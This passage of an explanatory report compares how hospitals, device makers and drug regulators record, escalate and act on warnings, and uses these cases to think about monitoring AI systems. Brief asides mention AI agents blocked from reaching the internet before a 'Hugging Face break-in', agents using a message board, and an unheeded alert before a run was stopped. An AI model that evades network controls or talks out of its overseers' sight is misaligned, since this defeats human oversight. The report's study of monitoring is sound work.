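Doctors overrode 59.6% of these alerts. In 650 of the 742 overrides, they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, but the override entry doesn't show whether they did. Calling such a warning dismissed would be premature, because the doctor may have put off the decision for a good reason. Some doctors apparently followed the advice later by placing orders outside the alert. Doctors who saw the alerts placed orders matching the recommendations more often than doctors in the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%), although they signed only about a third of the orders they started from inside the alert.

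Doctors postponed another 14.6% of the alerts by clicking "remind me next visit", which did not require a reason. Samal and colleagues think some doctors may have used the button as a workaround. If a company requires staff to explain why they closed a safety alert but lets them snooze it without explanation, they will probably snooze many alerts.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or irrelevant alerts stop paying attention even to the important ones, which researchers call alert fatigue. The Alabama hospital had the conditions for alert fatigue. Patients who triggered any allergy alerts triggered 11 on average, and only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug listed as the allergen. The rest involved related drugs, many of them unlikely to cause a reaction.

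Prescribers there overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital might be able to switch off 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts safely, so prescribers were probably right to override many of them. But when people override almost every alert, a single override is very weak evidence of whether they read that alert.

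Inboxes for test results fill up in a similar way. In focus groups for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (2011), clinicians at two veterans' facilities said they received large numbers of alerts unrelated to abnormal results, many of which they thought unnecessary. Timing was also a problem for hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), who said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart because they had opened it to do something else. The kidney disease alert appeared at that moment too, and one doctor complained in the comment box of not having met the patient yet.

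Fatigue is only one explanation for an override. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists others, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions. An investigator can partly separate these explanations by looking at how the same person handled other alerts. If a doctor gave the same reason 200 times that week, usually within a second or two, the reason attached to the 201st alert proves little. A stated reason deserves more weight if the doctor normally accepted some alerts and explained the rest. The pattern also matters for assigning blame, because the people who set up the alerts may have taught everyone else to click through them.

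### Passing the message to someone else

Hospitals have stricter rules for critical results, which suggest that a patient's life may be in danger. The Joint Commission accredits many US hospitals, and its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect since January 2026, require them to have written procedures that define a critical result and specify who reports it to whom and how long this may take. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics* (2026) suggest reporting critical results within 30 minutes of their release, and state that laboratories must keep records of the ones they report.

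Timed escalation passes an alert to someone else when the recipient doesn't respond. Suppose a laboratory finds a dangerously high potassium level at 02:00 and the software messages the ward doctor. If the doctor hasn't acknowledged the message by 02:15, it goes to the senior nurse, and if it is still unacknowledged at 02:30, to the consultant on call. The software logs each transfer with a name and a time, so an investigator can see where the message stalled. The rule also makes one person responsible at a time, unlike the double alerts in Houston.

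There is some evidence that adding an escalation step helps. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* (2019) reports that failed notifications fell considerably, especially for outpatients, after one hospital laboratory began calling the emergency medical service when it could not reach anyone else. But escalation depends on an accurate list of who is on duty. Laboratory technicians interviewed for *Push notifications for critical labs results* (2023), a pilot project in an intensive care unit, blamed many slow notifications on calling the wrong clinician or never getting a call back.

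It also matters what counts as meeting a time limit. The Joint Commission's limit is met when someone *reports* the result, and the Chinese hospital's 15-minute target is met when someone *acknowledges* it. Both can be met before the patient gets treatment, so a tired doctor can end the escalation with one click. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts is stricter because staff have to show that the alert is false or pause the activity. A hospital could come closer to this by counting its limit as met only when someone signs the statement of action that Singh and colleagues proposed.

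### Access logs in malpractice cases

US hospitals also keep a broader log of activity across the whole patient record, often called an audit trail. Federal privacy rules require it, as *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* (2022) explains. A typical log lists the date and time, the person's name and user ID, what they did, and which items they viewed or edited.

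The privacy rules were meant to protect patients from snooping, but lawyers now use the logs to check what clinicians say they knew. According to *Electronic fingerprints are making some malpractice claims indefensible*, most lawyers search for specific facts, such as when a physician looked at a test result.

Courts have often ordered hospitals to hand over the logs. In one New York case, a man had foot surgery, suffered tissue damage from poor blood supply, and lost his leg. He sued the hospital for diagnosing the problem too late, and an appeals court ordered it to produce 17 days of his audit trail (ECRI's *Hospital Must Produce Electronic Audit Trail in Case Involving Postsurgical Ischemic Injury* (2019) summarises the ruling). The law firm Marshall Dennehey describes a 2016 order that required Massachusetts General Hospital to disclose who had opened a patient's record, when, and what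 they looked at. In a 2012 Minnesota case, an audit trail was a main reason a judge refused to dismiss a claim against a doctor.

Hospitals have tried to keep the logs out of court by claiming peer review privilege, which keeps their internal reviews of care confidential. The legal newsletter Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS reports that a federal court in Illinois rejected this argument in a case about a child who died after brain surgery.

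Even a complete log is limited evidence of whether a doctor knew about a result. It records that someone used the doctor's account to open the result, but the doctor may have only glanced at it, misread it, or left the screen open for a colleague. It also omits phone calls and corridor conversations, so a doctor with no entry in the log may still have known about the result. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (2025) adds that software suppliers record different amounts of detail and that the logs contain errors.

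Reconstructing what was on the screen is harder still. An alert at the top of a list of five is much easier to notice than one among 200, but the system studied in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) did not keep past versions of a doctor's inbox. To rebuild one, the researchers had to collect a year of messages and work out which ones the doctor had not yet opened or deleted when the alert arrived.

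A Kentucky court partly solved this problem by letting a plaintiff inspect the record on site in the hospital's own system, as well as ordering a printout of the audit trail. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* questions why she needed both. She may have needed the inspection because a list of clicks doesn't show what was on the clinicians' screens. But the court refused to let her create a fictional patient, which might have shown how the system handled a new result.

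Obtaining a usable log can also take a long time. In *Peck v Chung* (2026), a malpractice case before the Supreme Court in New York County, the plaintiffs first asked the court for an audit trail in February 2025. In May they received three PDF files, one with 192 pages of mostly unreadable characters. They complained that times were missing or replaced by "NULL". Their expert found that 153 updates from June 2023 appeared in the log for the whole chart but not in the log for the doctor's notes, and she suspected deliberate manipulation.

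The doctor's lawyers replied that they had passed on everything the software supplier, CureMD, had sent them. A paralegal had converted the files to PDF because she had no program that could open one of them. The judge made no finding of tampering. He ordered the lawyers to hand over the original files and gave CureMD until March 19, 2026 to comply with a subpoena for full logs. The doctor herself had tried and failed to get the logs from CureMD more than a year earlier. Under her contract, she owned the health information she typed in, but CureMD owned the files and data that its software produced.

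## What near-miss reports in medicine capture and miss

An access log records only what people do on a computer. When a nurse notices that a syringe holds ten times the prescribed dose and throws it away, the hospital finds out only if the nurse reports it.

Hospitals want near-miss reports because near misses are more common than injuries. An error usually has to get past several checks before it hurts anyone, so a hospital that collects these reports can learn about a confusing label before it harms a patient. Staff also find near misses easier to discuss because nobody was hurt. A near miss also shows which check worked. If nurses keep catching wrong doses at the bedside, the hospital learns that the pharmacy's earlier check is failing and how much it depends on the nurses to catch the errors.

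Near misses are a biased sample because they include only the errors that somebody caught. The errors that injure patients may be the kinds that existing checks are bad at catching.

Medicine took the idea of near-miss reporting from aviation. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early on the way into Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names from the reports before sharing them.

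### What the forms cover

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the Common Formats, standard definitions and questions that hospitals can choose to use. AHRQ defines a near miss as an event that did not reach the patient, like the discarded syringe. If the nurse had injected the dose and the patient had been fine, AHRQ would class the event as an incident, not a near miss.

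AHRQ also has a category for unsafe conditions, which are circumstances that make an event more likely, such as two drugs in almost identical boxes. Reports of unsafe conditions are the clearest examples of warnings, because people make them before anything has gone wrong.

A person reporting a near miss picks the reason the event did not reach the patient. A built-in safeguard may have worked, the person who made the error may have noticed it, or a colleague, the patient or a relative may have stepped in. AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbook 2023*, which compiles national data from these reports, breaks the answers down by type of event. Reporters can also list contributing factors, such as poor communication or a lack of supervision.

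The diagnostic error form in AHRQ's *Common Formats for Event Reporting* (2022) has detailed options for how someone discovered the problem. One option is that staff found "new or previously unseen/overlooked clinical data". A reporter who chooses it then specifies whether staff found the data by chance, because a clinician asked for a search, or through deliberate tracking. This option comes close to identifying an unseen warning, but it combines cases that need different fixes, such as a scan result that nobody opened (unseen) and one that a doctor opened and skimmed (overlooked).

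England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service accepts records of incidents, risks, poor outcomes and good care. Staff normally record a near miss as an incident that caused no harm. They grade the physical and psychological harm, and describe in their own words what happened and what anyone did about it immediately. An investigator usually has to read that description to find out who noticed the problem and who intervened.

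Neither system appears to have a dedicated question about whether anyone had warned of the danger before, whom they told, or what that person did. If the nurse with the syringe had complained about the label two months earlier, the nurse could mention this in the free text, and a colleague investigating the event might read it. But AHRQ says narrative answers "cannot be aggregated", so nobody could use the national figures to count how many near misses followed an ignored complaint.

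Completed reports often contain less information than standard forms allow for. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, compared 19 completed reports with AHRQ's Common Formats. All 19 gave the date, the place and the clinical category, but only ten covered contributing factors, and six included the safety staff's summary of the event and the follow-up. The hospitals had completed these reports before AHRQ released its formats, so the gaps reflect what hospitals collected on their own.

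The auditors had hoped to examine 40 reports, but for 21 of them the hospitals had kept only archived details, often just the type of event and the date. The events were about two years old by then. If a nurse had mentioned an earlier warning in one of those reports, that mention was probably lost.

### How much goes unreported

To find out what hospitals miss, auditors need a list of events that does not rely on reports. The inspector general's office has made such a list twice. Each time, it took a national sample of patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and had clinicians search their medical records for harm caused by care. It then asked each hospital whether its own systems had captured the events found there.

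The second study's results appeared in July 2025 in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and a companion memo, Maxwell (2025), *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives further figures from the full report.

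| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

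The share of events captured rose from 14% in the 2012 study to 35% in the 2025 study. This is a fairer comparison than the usual one, the fall in missed events from 86% to 49%, which overstates the improvement because the later study put 16% of events in an "unclear" group that the earlier one did not have. The comparison of captured events is still loose, because the 2012 study counted events in incident reporting systems, while the 2025 study also counted those in other surveillance systems. Hospitals flagged more than half of the captured events in the later study through reviews of medical records, so staff may not have become more willing to report.

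Serious events were not much more likely to be reported. In the first study, staff reported only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability. Hospital administrators thought that in most of the unreported cases, staff had not seen the event as something to report, for instance because it involved no obvious error or was a known side effect. A quarter of all events were of a kind that staff usually reported. The administrators suspected that these went unreported because staff lacked time or because each person assumed someone else would report them, as in the Houston clinics where alerts went to two people. These explanations are the administrators' guesses, made long after the events.

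The reasons had changed little by the second study. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, hospital staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Hospitals also used different definitions, so one might have to record an event that another could leave out.

Some reports that staff did file went no further than their own department. In the 2012 study, 11 of the 40 went into specialised systems, such as a log of infections, and the hospital's central safety staff usually learned of these events only from a periodic summary. In one case, a nurse recorded a pressure ulcer in a wound-care log, and the safety staff could not see the entry until the end of the month.

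Hospitals did not investigate 12 of the 40 reports because they suspected the events were isolated and unlikely to recur. They may have been right about many of them, but a single report gives little basis for deciding that an event is isolated. Checking requires a search for similar events, and with 86% of events missing from the system, that search would often have found nothing.

Hospitals report even less to outside bodies. Maxwell found that federal or state rules required 15 of the 94 events captured in the later study to be reported externally, but that hospitals had reported only five of them. Hospitals sometimes misread the criteria or could not establish whether they had sent a report. One unreported event was a death that reviewers attributed to a five-day delay in surgery.

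Inspections are unlikely to fix this. Officials at US hospital accreditors told the auditors in the first study that they would not examine a hospital's reporting system unless they saw evidence of a problem, but a system that captures very little rarely produces such evidence. In 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that inspectors prioritise the rule requiring hospitals to track harm. The agency that runs Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation has been listed as "Closed Unimplemented" since November 2025.

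Neither study measured near misses. Both started from harm that clinicians could find in a medical record, and a discarded syringe usually isn't recorded there. The reporting rate for near misses could be lower than for harm, since an event without an injury is easy to forget by the end of a shift. It could also be higher, because people are less embarrassed to report an error they caught than one they made.

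### Why more reports may be good news

The number of near-miss reports a hospital receives is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that staff report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 near misses one year and staff report 10% of them, which makes 100 reports. The next year it reduces near misses to 800 and persuades staff to report 20%, which makes 160 reports. A reader who looked only at the report totals would wrongly conclude that safety had got much worse.

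The share of events reported also varies by type. In the 2012 study, staff reported all five of the falls that injured a patient, and none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Anyone who had only the reports would see the falls but miss fluid overload, which was almost five times as common in the sample. A fall is sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas fluid builds up over hours. Several administrators worried that this pattern pulls money towards preventing the events that are easiest to see.

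A low count is therefore ambiguous, like an empty alert queue. The ward may be safe, or its staff may have given up reporting. Adding reports from more hospitals does not help, because the total still lacks a denominator. The United States has a national programme for pooling reports through patient safety organizations, which offer hospitals legal protection for what they submit. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that the programme had fallen short in helping hospitals learn on a national scale.

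### What managers knew at the Countess of Chester Hospital

The forms do not record a warning's path upwards, so someone has to reconstruct it afterwards. A public inquiry did this on a large scale for the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, where an unusual number of babies died or collapsed in the neonatal unit in 2015 and 2016. Juries later convicted a nurse, Lucy Letby, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others. The government appointed a senior judge, Lady Justice Thirlwall, to lead the inquiry. According to a summary from the charity Patient Safety Learning, one of its tasks was to determine whether staff should have raised suspicions and called the police earlier.

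The Thirlwall Inquiry published *The Report* on September 15, 2026, ten years after the last of the deaths. Its three volumes include separate chapters on what the executives did in April and May 2016, on the exchanges between doctors and managers over two days that June, and on why nobody acted sooner.

Emails showed that senior managers had received a warning. In February 2016, the unit's lead consultant sent the medical director a review of the deaths and asked for a meeting. The meeting did not take place until May. Shortly before it, the consultant wrote that one nurse had been present at quite a few of the deaths and collapses.

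It was harder to establish what the managers had understood. The consultant maintained that he had made his concerns clear at the May meeting. The executives said nobody had told them then that doctors suspected deliberate harm. A colleague present at many deaths might be a poisoner, a poorly trained nurse or someone who worked a lot of shifts, and an email that mentions only her presence fits all three. William Lucas, the NASA centre director, offered a similar defence after the Challenger accident.

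In late June, after two brothers from a set of triplets died on successive days, the consultants asked managers to take Letby off the unit. From then on, executives could hardly claim not to know what the doctors feared. They moved her to an office job in July and commissioned outside reviews, but did not call the police until the following year. On those facts alone, an investigator might conclude that the executives had accepted the warning but handled it badly.

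Thirlwall's findings were harsher. According to *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026), the inquiry found that the chief executive, medical director and nursing director were unwilling to take the consultants' concerns seriously, acted to protect the hospital's reputation and obstructed a police investigation. On that reading, the executives dismissed the warning, partly through the outside reviews. Ham also criticises the report for an omission about the role of the hospital's board. The board sat above the executives, so its members need a separate label.

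People still dispute whether Letby harmed anyone. Private Eye's *The Lucy Letby Case* reports that Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, thinks she is "probably innocent". Senior managers asked Thirlwall to pause the inquiry while Letby's lawyers sought a review of the convictions. Thirlwall refused, and said at the last hearing in March 2025 that she would find "a total failure of safeguarding at every level" whatever the review decided.

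Her reasoning holds for who was warned, because the emails arrived and the managers responded to them whether or not the suspicion was correct. It also holds for much of the blame, because a hospital has to act on a credible fear for a child's safety before anyone can prove it. But if Letby is innocent, the lessons about stopping a murderous nurse lose most of their basis, and investigators would need to search separately for missed warnings about other possible causes of the deaths, such as poor care.

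The consultants' suspicion came from comparing many events with the staff rota, so an incident form for each death would not have conveyed this warning. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. A nurse who works extra shifts or looks after the sickest babies will be present at more collapses by chance, so an investigator also needs to know who was on duty when no baby collapsed.

### Near misses without a witness

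A hospital near miss usually has a witness who knows that something nearly went wrong, such as the nurse holding the syringe. An AI near miss may be recorded only in a log. For example, OpenAI's network controls blocked an attempt to reach the internet two days before the Hugging Face break-in. In a hospital, an error stopped by a safeguard would be worth reporting, but apparently nobody at OpenAI looked at the blocked attempt at the time.

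Much of what encourages hospital staff to report, such as confidentiality, which may persuade a frightened nurse to come forward, will therefore not help get logs read. A company has to decide in advance which events a program should pick out of the logs, and the program will miss kinds of danger that nobody thought of.

A large advantage of logs is that they can supply the missing denominator. A company that keeps its chatbot's conversations can draw a random sample, have experts look for dangerous answers, and estimate how many its monitors missed. The inspector general's reviewers did much the same with medical records. This is hardly possible for near misses in a hospital, because so many leave no trace.

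However, a chatbot's log often ends before the outcome. If a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller and the customer types nothing more, the log looks the same whether they noticed the mistake or took the dose and fell ill. AHRQ's question about why an event did not reach the patient is still worth copying for AI, with choices such as a filter, a human reviewer or the user, but the answer will often be "unknown".

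Counting near misses is also different for AI. Two nurses who report wrong doses have usually seen two separate errors, while 5,000 dangerous answers from a chatbot may all come from one fault in the model. In that case, the count mostly reflects how many people asked a question that triggers the fault. Companies would learn more by grouping near misses by cause and recording how many users encountered each cause.

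An employee who reads the log becomes a witness to the near miss, so the hospital findings apply again. The employee may not think the event counts as harm, may take it for a known side effect of testing, or may assume a colleague has already reported it. The OpenAI team that saw agents using the message board in late May was in this position.

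## How drug-safety agencies log a signal from first report to decision

Hospital incident forms mostly record what happened to a patient. Drug regulators also need to record how they assessed the reports they received, because a single report of a side effect rarely proves anything. If a cardiologist finds damaged heart valves in a woman who takes a diabetes drug, the drug may have caused the damage, or childhood rheumatic fever may have. Somebody has to collect such reports, work out whether a group of them points to a real danger, and decide what to do. European regulators must record these decisions and the reasons for them, even when they decide to do nothing.

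Regulators call this work pharmacovigilance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a safety signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a medicine and an effect, where the link is likely enough to be worth checking. A known side effect can also produce a signal if it is more frequent or severe than doctors thought.

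### The dates on a single report

Most signals start with individual case reports. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect in the European Union since March 18, 2026, a case needs four things before a company can report it: a patient, a reporter, a medicine and a suspected reaction. The patient and the reporter must be "identifiable", but this only requires enough detail to show that they exist, such as a patient's age or initials.

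Companies and regulators exchange these reports in an electronic format called E2B(R3). It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The format has separate fields for the date the sender first received the case and the date of the most recent information (ICH, 2013). The table follows an invented case through these fields.

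| Date | What happens | What the report records |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | A cardiologist tells a company's sales representative about a 61-year-old woman with valve damage | Date first received: March 2 |
| March 9 | The representative tells the company's safety department | Nothing |
| March 10 | The safety department writes the report | Date of creation: March 10 |
| March 20 | The cardiologist sends the patient's heart scan | Date of most recent information: March 20 |
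| March 25 | A reviewer at the company corrects a diagnosis code | No new date; the report is marked as an amendment |

If the reaction is serious and missing from the product's label, the company has 15 calendar days to report it. The period starts when anyone at the company, or a contractor acting for it, has the four minimum facts. The deadline is therefore March 17, and the representative's delay has used nearly half the time. The heart scan starts a new 15-day period for a follow-up report, but the corrected code does not, so a company cannot restart the period by editing its own files.

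An investigator could tell from the dates March 2 and March 10 that the case took eight days to become a report, but not where it was in the meantime. The format has no field for the conversation on March 9. The warning had not reached the head of safety until then, even though the company officially knew about it on March 2.

When one organisation forwards a case to another, it enters the date it first received the case. Comparing the versions would show when the case reached each organisation, which is roughly equivalent to labelling a warning separately at each level. To trace a case within an organisation, the investigator still needs emails and call logs.

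Under the four-fact rule, a message that begins "Twenty patients experienced", an example from the European Medicines Agency, does not count as a case until someone can link a reaction to a specific patient. The company has to follow it up, but the 15-day deadline for a case report does not start running until that link is made, even though the message is more alarming than a report about one patient. An investigator who looked only at awareness dates could therefore miss the most important warning the company received.

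Under the same guideline, companies should keep the reporter's own description of the event, and staff who receive it should pass it on unfiltered. Companies may add their own assessment if they clearly identify it as theirs.

### When a company counts as knowing

Under the US *Medical Device Reporting* rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021 edition), a manufacturer "becomes aware" of an ordinary reportable event, such as a serious injury, when any employee does. It then has 30 calendar days to report the event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

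The manufacturer has only five working days to report if the events call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The deadline runs from when an employee who manages regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose duties include collecting or reporting adverse events, becomes aware that action is needed. The employee may learn this from any information, including an analysis of trends. The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit* still included this wording in June 2026.

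Suppose a repair technician hears that an insulin pump failed and put a patient in intensive care. The manufacturer has 30 days to report the failure, whether or not the technician tells anyone. Even if the technician realises that the same fault could affect thousands of pumps, the five-day reporting period starts only when a supervisor or someone who handles adverse events realises it too.

The distinction is reasonable because any employee can recognise that a patient was hurt, but deciding that a whole product line needs fixing takes expertise. If every technician's hunch started a five-day deadline, there would be many false alarms. But a manager can delay the more urgent deadline by discouraging technicians from sharing their suspicions. A company has less to gain from this under a rule that counts every employee's knowledge.

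The drug guideline is also broader in that it includes contractors, while the device definition mentions only employees. If a patient complains to a call centre hired by a drug company, the company's reporting period begins.

Both rules attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm so that the firm cannot delay reporting by withholding information from its safety department. They set a reporting deadline but do not settle whether a court assigning blame would treat the firm as having known. Under the device rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm, which removes one reason to stay silent.

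The device rules are unusually helpful on events a company decides not to report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*, in the text current in June 2026, requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to keep all documentation of their deliberations on whether an event was reportable. Manufacturers must keep the file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it. The 2021 text lets physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers judge that a device did not cause an injury, provided the company keeps the information they relied on.

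A similar duty would have required OpenAI to record why its on-call staff thought the June 27 alert did not justify stopping the run. The comparison is loose because the device rule covers the decision to tell the regulator, and a company could document that decision fully without recording why it left the product on sale.

### Finding a pattern by counting

Nobody can read every report with equal care, so analysts use statistics to find combinations of drug and reaction that come up unusually often. One of the simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis described in 2001. Suppose a database contains these reports:

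| | Valve damage | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diabetes drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Valve damage makes up 20 of the drug's 1,000 reports (2%), compared with 500 of 100,000 (0.5%) for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 2% divided by 0.5%, which is 4. At the other drugs' rate, the drug would have had about 5 reports of valve damage instead of 20.

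Evans and his colleagues suggested looking more closely at any combination with at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The chi-squared test checks whether chance could easily explain the difference. This example easily meets all three thresholds. The 95% confidence interval for its PRR runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the PRR compares reports, not patients, so it does not show that people who take the drug are four times as likely to get valve damage. The database does not show how many people took the drug and stayed well. Diabetes itself raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors may have been reporting damage the patients would have had anyway. A newspaper article about the drug could also have prompted cardiologists to report cases they would normally have ignored.

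The ratio can change even when the drug's risk to heart valves has not. If doctors stopped bothering to report the drug's well-known nausea and it received 500 fewer reports as a result, valve damage would be 20 of 500 reports, or 4%, and the PRR would rise to 8. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a scandal about a different drug added 1,500 reports of valve damage to the comparison group, the background share would rise to about 2% and the PRR would fall to about 1. The signal would disappear even though the diabetes drug was still just as harmful.

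A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a reason to read the individual reports. The European Medicines Agency accepts that analysts need not investigate every high value, and that some drug-event combinations with unremarkable values deserve a closer look. An analyst who looks at a high PRR and decides not to pursue it has dismissed a warning, and that decision is often correct.

### Europe's path from signal to decision

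The European Medicines Agency (EMA), national regulators and drug companies look for signals, partly in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. The EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) makes the main decisions about a signal. Regulators track signals in a shared system, the European Pharmacovigilance Issues Tracking Tool (EPITT).

| Step | What happens | Record | How the signal can stop |
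|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A regulator or company picks out a possible link | The organisation's own files | Nobody selects it |
| Validation | The same organisation checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis | Its own tracking system; regulators also enter validated signals in EPITT | It is "non-validated" |
| Confirmation | The responsible national authority or PRAC member decides whether the committee should examine it | The decision in EPITT, with a justification for any refusal | It is "non-confirmed" |
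| Prioritisation | PRAC decides how urgent it is and whether it needs a full assessment | Agenda, minutes and timetable | PRAC needs no further assessment, or moves it to another procedure |
| Assessment | An appointed PRAC member examines all the available evidence | An assessment report | The evidence does not support a new risk |
| Recommendation | PRAC recommends what to do | A recommendation on the EMA's website | PRAC recommends no action beyond routine monitoring |

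The decision on whether to confirm a signal is due within 30 days. The guideline lists typical reasons for refusing confirmation: another procedure is already dealing with the problem, the product information for similar medicines already covers it, new data add little to an earlier review, or the evidence is too limited. The reason for a refusal is sent to the EMA and all PRAC members, and the EMA also shares it with companies.

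If PRAC wants a full assessment, it normally gives companies two months to send data and takes another two months to assess them. It can then ask for more data and repeat the process. Its possible recommendations range from a new warning in the package leaflet to an inspection of the company. "No action" is also one of the listed recommendations, so the committee has to adopt it as a conclusion. The EMA publishes a cumulative list of all the signals PRAC has discussed, with links to the minutes.

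EU law also requires companies to be able to trace how and when they investigated a safety concern, what they decided, and how and when they decided it. Many companies send regulators a periodic safety report that lists new, ongoing and closed signals. Its standard table has columns for the dates the company detected and closed each signal. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), a company that refutes a signal must present the evidence against a causal link. It may not exclude a case merely because the doctor who reported it thought the drug was not responsible.

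The practice most worth copying for AI is recording the reason and date when a signal is rejected. In the guideline, even "refuted" means only that a causal link "cannot be established at that point in time". If a regulator rejected a signal in January because there were only three cases, and there are nine by June, a colleague can see from the record that the original reason no longer holds, which a note saying only "closed" would not show. EU law also requires regulators to pay special attention when new signals follow a non-confirmed one for the same medicine.

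The system's main gap is at the detection stage. EPITT contains validated signals, so an outsider searching it would not find a high PRR that an analyst set aside before validation. The analyst's organisation should have its own record of its screening, but a PRAC member might never see it. AI monitors produce far more alerts than reach a senior committee, so a central log designed this way would miss most of the early decisions about those alerts.

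### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* amended these rules. Most of it has applied since February 12, 2026, including updated standards for identifying medicines and a restatement of the four minimum facts. Two changes to how companies handle signals took effect in August 2025.

Under the old rules, a company that found and validated a new signal in EudraVigilance had to inform regulators, in some cases on a separate form. In practice, this applied only to a limited list of substances in a pilot that began in February 2018. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that the pilot has ended and companies no longer send the form. Every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area must now monitor EudraVigilance, but uses its own internal process to handle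 the signals it finds.

More companies therefore have to look for signals, but fewer of their intermediate judgements go directly to regulators. A signal that a company is unsure about may first appear in a periodic report or a request to change the product information. Under the 2017 guideline, companies should still notify regulators of urgent problems within three working days, so the risk is mainly with concerns that look minor at first. For those, an investigator now relies more on the company's own files.

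The 2017 text of Module IX still gives instructions for a form that companies no longer submit. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to revise the module in the second quarter of 2026, but in August it still described the revision as upcoming on its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page.

### The FDA's public list

In the United States, FDA staff open an entry in an internal tracking system for each "newly identified safety signal" that they decide to evaluate. Specialists from several offices examine the signal and record the outcome. Much less of this work is public than in Europe.

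Since 2007, federal law has required the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals of serious risks, and other new safety information, that it finds in its database of side-effect reports. Each entry names the drug, the suspected problem and the current status. The FDA may still be evaluating the signal, or it may have changed the drug's label or concluded that no action is needed. The agency cautions that being on the list does not mean a drug has the risk.

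Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues followed these entries in a 2022 study in the *BMJ*. The FDA listed 603 potential signals from 2008 to 2019 and had resolved 413 of them by December 2021. It took regulatory action on 322, nearly always by changing the label, and none on the other 91. The remaining 190 were still unresolved about two years or more after the FDA listed them.

The list is valuable because it makes unresolved signals public. In a private queue, a warning can go unanswered for years without anyone outside noticing. For the 91 signals that the FDA closed without action, though, the list usually includes the FDA's conclusion but not its reasoning. A doctor can see that the FDA considered the problem, but cannot tell whether it found good evidence of safety or too little evidence of harm. The list also leaves out signals that came only from other sources, such as clinical trials.

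### Mediator: years of warnings without a decision

The European process described above dates from 2012. France had side-effect reports, regional monitoring centres and expert committees long before then, but they failed badly over benfluorex, which the French company Servier sold as Mediator from 1976.

Servier marketed benfluorex, sold as Mediator, for people with high blood fats and for overweight people with diabetes, but many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. The body converts benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that Servier had developed. Fenfluramine and a closely related drug left the market in 1997 after doctors linked them to heart valve damage. Mediator stayed on sale in France until November 2009. Around five million people there had taken it, and estimates of the deaths it caused range from about 500 to 2,000.

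The regulator received several warnings about Mediator. In 1998, senior doctors from the French health insurance funds wrote to it about the drug's widespread use for slimming. In February 1999, Georges Chiche, a cardiologist in Marseille, reported valve damage in a patient taking the drug. That same year, other doctors reported a case of pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in the lungs. A regional centre was already investigating the drug on the regulator's behalf.

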